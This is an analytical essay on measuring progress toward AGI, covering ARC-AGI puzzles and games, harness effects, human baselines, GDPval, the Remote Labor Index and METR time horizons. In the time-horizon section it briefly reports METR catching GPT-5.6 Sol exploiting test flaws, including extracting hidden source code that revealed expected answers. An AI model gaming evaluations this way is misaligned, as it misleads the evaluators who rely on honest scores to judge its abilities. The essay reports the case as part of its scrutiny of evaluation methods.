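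A general factor describes how a group of models differ from one another, so it would not show that any particular model is an AGI. Ilić and Gignac interpreted the one they found as a sign of achievement, something like accumulated knowledge, rather than intelligence. Companies train their models on much of the same text and aim at the same benchmarks, which could by itself produce a strong common factor. Krakauer proposes that a claim to be approaching AGI should mean that a single factor is coming to dominate the correlations between test scores. By that standard, the models of 2023 were closer to AGI than their successors, although the successors scored higher on the tests.

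All ten abilities still need to be tested, because the factor can miss a weakness in one of them. All five benchmarks in the main analysis consist of written questions about knowledge, mathematics, science and code, and none tests whether a model remembers anything the next day. Even if one did, an ability on which every model scored zero would not affect the factor, because the models would not differ. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and further mathematics tests would not have revealed its memory score.

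## Testing how well a system learns what it has not met before

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, would rather measure how efficiently a system learns new skills than list the skills it already has, because a developer with enough training data can give a system almost any particular skill.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet describes how designers can make a system skilled without making it intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by giving it an enormous amount of practice. With no limit on either, they can produce a system that is very good at any number of tasks but almost unable to do a new one. Suppose two people pass the same driving test, one after 20 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. Both get the same result, but most of us would expect the first to learn to drive a forklift sooner.

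Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. To measure this, testers must account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how much the tasks differed from what it had practiced. He thinks they should compare a general AI with people, with both starting from similar basic knowledge.

Equating intelligence with efficient learning seems to leave something out. A retired judge may learn a new card game slowly and still reason better about a legal dispute than a student who learns quickly. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify testing how efficiently a system learns.

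The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, applies the idea to AGI. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill people can, just as efficiently. Nobody can test every skill, so the foundation looks for unfamiliar tasks that ordinary people can do and current AI can't.

### From still puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. The player sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule. Players need no knowledge beyond the kind that children acquire before about age four, such as what counts as an object.

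Language models made little progress on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles in the same format. People took about five minutes on each, on average, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

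ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on large numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned could happen. The foundation's technical report on its next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. Even if the model has never seen the private puzzles, it has then practised on similar ones.

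The report's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received ARC-AGI puzzles as tables of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which match ARC-AGI's colours. This is good evidence that ARC-AGI material was in the training data. It doesn't show whether Google put it there deliberately or how much of the score depended on it.

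ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them and keeps 55 for testing companies' models and another 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them, so that practice on the public games helps less. The designers also treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

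### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any square. Nobody explains the controls or how to win. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has a series of levels, and later levels combine things the player had to discover in earlier ones.

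ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The public game cd82 uses all four. The player explores by pressing keys, and finds that one rotates a container and another dips it in paint. Modelling means inferring from this that the container's position decides which side gets the paint. Goal-setting means guessing that the goal is to copy a small pattern in the top left corner. Planning and execution means working out which turns and dips will produce the pattern, and changing the plan if they don't.

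Eight of the eleven people who played the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82 finished it, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on it in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model had worked out by its fourth action that the key rotated the container and had seen the paint by its sixth, but never combined the two facts into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the old arcade game Breakout and played accordingly. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a different game despite misunderstanding what clicking did, but the mistake mattered on the second level.

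The score depends on how many actions the player takes. An action is a key press or click that affects the game, while thinking, writing notes and running tools cost nothing. If the system needs *a* actions to finish a level and the human baseline is *h*, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the first. The total score is the average over all the games.

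Oddly, the formula can score a system that gets stuck partway through a game above one that finishes it. In a five-level game, a system that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck for good scores 40%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, when it could score at most 4% for it.

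In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that the squaring penalizes slower play for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human level. This is a fair reason not to read 0.4% as "0.4% as intelligent as a person". But the replays show that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 misunderstood the games, and a more lenient formula would not have changed that.

### What the human baseline measures

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that, at launch, humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. The human score means that at least two members of the public had finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

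About ten people tried each candidate game, most of them in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The designers revised or dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which total 145 finishes in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of fourteen finished the hardest, bp35. The private games are harder, so their completion rate was probably lower.

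The rule that at least two testers must finish a game also lets some very hard games through by luck. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten testers will finish it is about 26%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes this point about the earlier puzzles, which ARC Prize selected in a similar way.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but switched to the median finisher because a lucky early choice could decide who came second. On an easy level that nearly everyone finishes, the median finisher is close to a typical person. Only two of fourteen people finished the last level of bp35, and the slower one is the baseline, so a system that equals it has matched the second-best of the fourteen. The baseline is therefore most demanding on the hard levels, which also carry the most weight.

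A typical human tester scored well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average was 48% on the public games, and momom2 puts it between 40% and 80%. OpenAI benefits from a low human average, but 48% fits the finishing rate fairly well.

The average probably understates what people can do, though. Testers received at least $115 for turning up and only $5 more for each game they finished. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, although nobody asked players to stop before twenty. Some of those players would presumably have finished with more reason to keep going. A reasonable human level for these games is somewhere between the average tester and the median finisher, so it makes sense to compare an AI system with both.

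### The scores from March to November 2026

No leading model reached 1% when ARC Prize launched the test. Scores rose slowly until July and then very quickly. The table combines ARC Prize's published scores with the standard-harness results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's end-of-year announcement.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Highest score ARC Prize lists |
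|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1% in November, so three companies had models above 97%. A model could do well on the still puzzles and badly on the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, although a different harness might have raised its ARC-AGI-3 score.

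Astra finished the games efficiently. In the harness that keeps its reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes, unlike those of earlier models, described each game in a compact code of its own, with symbols for the objects, the rules and the planned moves. GPT-5.5 had kept switching its guess about which old game it was playing.

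Counting actions is only one way to measure efficiency. The technical report calls it an "opinionated decision" to use actions as a proxy for data, time, computing and risk as well. This choice favors a player that can think without a time limit between moves, while human testers had at most 30 minutes for a game. It also leaves out money. Astra needs less experience of a game than people do, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses.

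### What the 37-point gap means

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move.

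GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two API features, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that compresses a long record. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet replied that a harness is off limits if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that general settings any customer can use are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize had a second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses such settings. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses.

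Memory affected Astra's scores far more than the amount of reasoning did. Companies let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it scored twice as high with reasoning switched off (35.2%) as with a little of it (17.5%). ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

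TNW is right that the 99.9% score belongs to the model and harness together, but so does the 62.7% score. The standard harness also controls what the model remembers, and keeps less of it. Astra has no score without any harness, because a language model can't press a key on its own.

Chollet's argument about skill suggests that a test should not credit a system for help that contains task-specific skill, which developers can build into a harness just as they can supply it through training data. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another game, bp35. ARC Prize took this as a sign that scores achieved with a specially engineered harness provide little evidence about progress towards AGI, since the harness's strategies work on some games and fail on others.

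*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much such engineering can achieve. Frieder built a competition entry around an open model, compressed it to fit on a single graphics card and ran it without internet access. The agents tested their guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, above Astra's 62.7%, though under different conditions. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one, which means that much of the intelligence behind the score was Frieder's.

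OpenAI's two features are different because they contain nothing about the games. The 99.9% also seems to meet the rule that ARC Prize announced in the spring. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that anything a company puts behind its public API counts as part of the model, provided that it serves customers generally and doesn't target the test. Help that someone adds in front of the API doesn't count.

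The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, without having to rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter gives a model roughly what those testers had. The standard harness gives it less, and a third setup, in which Astra could write and run its own programs, gives it more, since the testers had neither a computer to program nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That may be right, but no one has tested people under similar conditions, so there is no human baseline for it.

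The best single figure for comparing Astra with people is therefore 99.9%, as long as it is reported as the score of a system with a working memory. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. It also usefully measures how well a model chooses what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness, but Astra scores higher when both models can keep their reasoning.

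The gap also matters less than it seems. If the average tester scored about 48% on the public games, and probably less on the harder private ones, Astra beat the average tester even in the standard harness. Whether it also matched the median finisher depends on the harness.

### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI

The foundation wrote that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" by ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency. It still declined to call the model AGI, for two reasons. It had said from the start that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. The test also covers very little of what people can learn, because its games are small and self-contained, always give the same result for the same action in the same situation, and each have a fixed goal.

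ARC Prize can't fairly be accused of changing its standard on this point, because the foundation stated it beforehand. In the spring, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that saturating the test would not mean AGI, but that as long as it remained unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". The two claims are consistent, provided that every AGI could win the games.

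Donkers was less successful with a personal forecast. He believed that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would saturate the test, and that a big lab would not manage it by spending more money and using more computing power. Less than six months after the launch, OpenAI's language model Astra saturated it. His forecast was probably wrong, unless OpenAI changed much more in Astra than it has announced.

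Some of the foundation's other statements are harder to reconcile with its refusal. *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page ARC Prize published before the launch, said that people could declare AGI once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". The article on human performance opened with the claim that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", and called the test data the "receipt" showing that it is not here yet. A reader could reasonably have expected the foundation to announce AGI when a system matched human efficiency on its test.

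ARC Prize could argue that success on the 55 grid games does not establish AGI, because its definition requires a system to learn *any* skill that a human can, and the games are a small sample of those. This is a good defence, but it would have applied just as well in March. If the games are that narrow, phrases like "learn like a human" always overstated what they test.

ARC-AGI-3 counts only a system's actions inside the game, whereas Chollet's definition takes account of how much practice the system has already had. The foundation doesn't stress this difference, but it is another reason for caution, because Astra may have practised on far more games in training than any person plays in a lifetime. Kamradt said in the spring that ARC Prize always asks companies whether they have trained on its tests, but the foundation's write-up of Astra doesn't report an answer. If OpenAI did train the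 model on thousands of similar games, the result would still show that Astra learns new games of this kind efficiently, but it would be weaker evidence about how well Astra learns to do other things.

The other reason is that a player has to carry what it learned from one level to the next, but only until the game ends. Someone who played cd82 last week would probably still remember the trick with the paint. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether Astra would, so Astra could earn the same score and still get a zero for long-term memory storage on the checklist of Hendrycks and colleagues.

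Kamradt described ARC Prize's position as a "falsifiable claim" that we don't have AGI because people can do these problems and AI can't. Astra has removed the basis for that claim for these games. Kamradt also said that an AI that "can do anything a human can" would settle the matter, but no finite set of tests can show that an AI meets that standard. The technical report describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people, and accepts that this gap is by definition a moving target.

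ARC Prize appears to mean that AGI arrives when it can no longer find tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't. This standard is sensible and doesn't rely on one benchmark. But failing to find such tasks doesn't prove that none exist, and the foundation decides how long to keep looking. It could fix this by naming a stopping point. For example, it could commit to calling a system AGI if the system reaches the human baseline on three very different new tests in a row, each designed by ARC Prize after the system's release. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but critics could then hold the foundation to it.

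### The December results and the next test

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. According to Faisal, 8,466 teams took part. Four passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for that contest's grand prize. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best entry scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Entries had to run offline and winners had to publish their methods, so the results are better evidence of what anyone can now build than of what the best models can do.

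The foundation also said the leading companies' models had shown in 2026 that they could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally, and gave the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. It thinks such work, like the games, requires choosing goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If so, success on ARC-AGI-3 has some bearing on tasks very different from coloured grids, which makes the games better evidence of general ability than their narrow format suggests.

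The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to target what the foundation calls the "invention gap", tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The foundation had already mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) as possible subjects when it published Astra's results in September.

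This could change what a failure shows about a system. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people could pass them, so a system that failed lacked something that ordinary people have. Most people never produce an important new idea, and hardly anyone could improve an AI system. If ARC-AGI-4 contains small inventions that members of the public manage in twenty minutes, a failure will still count against AGI. But if it requires inventions that only exceptional people achieve, a system could fail it and still learn every ordinary skill as efficiently as a person does. To show which kind of test it has built, ARC Prize would need to publish the human results before the first AI scores.

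## Testing whether a system can do human work

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar to the player, but they are small, and playing them isn't a job. Another way to judge a system is to give it work that employers pay people to do. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which a machine would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of jobs it could do acceptably. OpenAI's charter sets a stricter standard, under which an AGI must be highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work.

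### Making the charter's standard measurable

"Most" work could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most of the wages paid. In an economy with 60 shop and warehouse workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each, a system that could do all the office work would cover 40% of the workers but two thirds of the wages. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, whereas the tests below cover only work done at a computer.

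The list of jobs and their wages also needs to come from a fixed year. Once machines can do a kind of work cheaply, employers stop paying people much for it, as happened to the clerks who did calculations by hand. If "economically valuable work" always means whatever people currently earn money for, the standard rises each time a system meets part of it.

Anyone who claims that a system can do human work must also choose which people to compare it with, whether new recruits, typical workers or experts. Sarma and colleagues define AGI much as OpenAI's charter does, but they accept performance "at or above human level" and put less weight on autonomy. A system that performs as well as a typical accountant but needs a manager's help could therefore meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

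To measure autonomy, testers can count the minutes people spend writing instructions, answering the system's questions, and checking and correcting its work. They should record cost separately, because a system that uses $1,000 of computing to do a $100 job is able to do the job, even though it is too expensive for employers to use.

### Samples of professional work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to cover a wide range of office work. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the company started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a customer's request and a price list, while following World Health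 Organization standards. Other experts compare the AI's file with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the model could do 74% of the jobs. Each task comes with complete instructions, so the model never has to find out what the customer wants, and it gets no feedback. About one task in twenty requires an outlook for a period that has since passed, such as the energy market in early 2025, so a model that can search the web can look up what happened. Brand and Burnham also note that OpenAI says little about how it stops the judges from rewarding superficial polish.

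Two later benchmarks change different parts of this design. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, gives the model tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, along with a set of files, many of them irrelevant. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
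|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them | Real commissions |
| Judge | Human experts | An AI with a list of facts to check | Human evaluators |
| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

The scores in different columns are not comparable. Mercor's experts revised their tasks to make them harder for AI, so the 30% is weak evidence of how difficult legal or banking work is in general. The RLI includes only projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, so it leans towards design, animation and architecture, which language models handle less well than text.

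### Paid projects from start to finish

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the RLI's projects come from 23 kinds of freelance work and took people more than 6,000 hours in total. In one project, the client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants a clean plan, several furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Its automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

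*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the highest share of projects an AI system completed acceptably rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the July figure as 16.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top result, completing about 38 of 240 projects acceptably. Better test conditions explain some of the rise. The first agents had one hour and little of the right software, while those tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.8 had the same help and reached only 8.3%, so much of the improvement probably came from the model itself, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

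That budget was up to $150 a project, while clients had paid the freelancers an average of $600. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, counting the money spent on failed ones. The client might also have to pay someone to find the acceptable projects. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the model would pay much less for each acceptable one.

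Good work is hard to identify. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice the mismatch, and current agents are still weak at operating such programs.

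### Simulated computers and a real workplace

Simulated tasks take less work to score. In OSWorld 2.0, the system operates a virtual desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, and software checks the result. Testers can repeat a task exactly, and mistakes do no harm. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. The OSWorld score includes partial credit, which can overstate how useful a system is. An agent that fills in nine fields of a payment form correctly but gets the account number wrong has done most of the task, yet the money goes to the wrong person.

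An employer can also try the systems on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer, so the sample is narrow, but its staff know what the finished work is for, and people hired to judge sample tasks usually don't.

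### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The system itself usually works several times faster than the person.

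METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

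P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The curve fits both results when h is 4 hours and b is 1, because 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 and 1 / (1 + 16/4) = 0.2. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore four hours, even if it never tried a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and by the same formula its 99% horizon is about 2.4 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

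The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

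The exact time horizon in hours is much less certain than the trend. METR's previous task set (METR, January 2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on this set was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

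The human times may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because counting only successful attempts makes tasks look quicker than they are. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

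Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model can also cheat. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

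### Why a long horizon doesn't show breadth

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new recruit who doesn't know the project, since an experienced employee would finish sooner. It expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to vary by factors of a hundred or more, so a model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in something else.

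The RLI provides the best evidence for this. The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from how long its projects took humans, but the models' success rate didn't fall as the projects got longer. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a new video game. The curve above assumes that longer tasks are harder, so where they aren't, the time horizon it produces is meaningless.

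METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose research questions is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

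### Evidence from deployment

People who use a system in their own work learn things that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether checking its output takes longer than doing the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) described how agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 79% for checking on training runs, but only about 25% for complex code that runs finished models. Some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day. OpenAI said that people were still central to the work.

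*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes.

The title goes too far, since METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work. But Naam is right to criticise anyone who takes a 27-hour horizon to mean that a company can hand three days' work to an AI. OpenAI's two results also suggest that task length matters less in practice than on METR's tests. If agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but reach 80% only on 12-minute tasks, many of their failures on short tasks must have a cause other than length. But researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and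 they may give it the awkward ones or keep those for themselves, so the tasks behind these rates are not a fair sample of all the work.

Data about the wider economy could eventually show whether a system replaces workers or raises output. These data lag behind the system's ability because employers have to buy the system, connect it to their records, reorganise the work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. The law may also require a licensed person to sign the result. The survey of AI researchers described earlier put full automation of labour 69 years after machines that can outperform people at every task, an extreme estimate of this delay.

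The figures can also overstate what a system can do. A company may cut staff because it believes the advertising, or because sales are down, and rehire them later. Sarma and colleagues sensibly recommend basing safety measures on what systems can do, while adjusting jobs policy as employment and productivity change. Whether a system is an early AGI is a question about ability, so someone judging it shouldn't wait for effects to appear in national economic statistics.

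### Value and generality

One objection to the whole approach is that something can be valuable without being general. Smartphones earn their makers billions of dollars a year, but nobody calls a phone an early AGI. The objection is decisive against any test based on revenue, including the $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. It is weaker against the charter, which requires a system to do most kinds of valuable work, because a phone only helps its owner do that work.

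A harder case would be a company that trained a separate program for each of a thousand occupations and sold them as one product. The product might meet the charter's standard but be unable to learn another occupation, which is Chollet's complaint about skill without learning. Testers could check for this by including work that didn't exist when the system was trained, or procedures particular to one employer, and seeing whether the system learns them as fast as a new recruit.

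Supporters of work-based tests can reply that real work requires many abilities at once, while most other tests isolate them. To redesign the bathroom, an agent has to read a plan, work out dimensions, build a model, choose materials and notice its own mistakes. The picture GPT-5.5 submitted might have scored well on a separate test of image generation, but the project showed that the bathroom model behind it was poor. Some other tests also combine abilities, as ARC-AGI-3 does with exploring and planning. Existing work benchmarks still omit some of the most important combinations, such as remembering what a client disliked last month and using it in a conversation today.

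### What would count as partial

By this standard, a partial AGI could be a system that does some occupations completely and cannot do others. This is close to Nilsson's fraction of jobs, which nobody measures today. None of the benchmarks covers a whole job, including its meetings, interruptions and responsibility for past decisions. The RLI's 15.8% is a share of projects, so it would be wrong to report it as a share of occupations.

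Partial AGI could also mean a system that does some of the tasks in every occupation. Today's benchmarks mostly measure this, and GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, is the broadest. Its average could hide an occupation in which a model nearly always fails, so anyone relying on it should publish the score for each occupation. With only 30 tasks per occupation, chance alone would typically move a score of 74% by about eight points, so only large differences between occupations are meaningful.

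A third possibility is a system that can do all the tasks in an occupation as long as a person supervises it. The natural measure is how much human time the work still takes. Suppose a person spends an hour checking each piece of work and redoes it from scratch if it is bad. On a seven-hour GDPval task with a 74% success rate, the average human time is 1 + 0.26 × 7, or about 2.8 hours, which saves about 60%. On a 29-hour RLI project with a 15.8% success rate, the average is about 25.4 hours, which saves about 12%. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises bad work and that bad drafts are worthless, and neither is quite true.

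Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly on these benchmarks to change jobs in roughly this way, with people spending less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating and checking them. No benchmark in the table measures the human time that remains, although OpenAI's data about its own researchers are a start. Anyone who calls a system partial AGI because it saves human time needs to set a limit on how much time remains. Otherwise spreadsheets, which have saved accountants many hours, would count too. The claim could be that a system leaves people with no more than a tenth of the original hours in most of the occupations on a dated list. An employer could then disprove it by keeping a timesheet.

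## Inferring general intelligence from test results

When a system does well on tests of cognitive ability, learning and professional work, someone who concludes that it is generally intelligent may be making two inferences. The first is that it would also do well on the far larger number of tasks that nobody tested. The second is that it has the kind of intelligence that people use to do the tasks. Under a definition based on task performance, such as Legg and Goertzel's, only the first inference is necessary. People who think that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers need both.

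### Likelihood ratios

A result supports a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = P(result | general ability) / P(result | no general ability),

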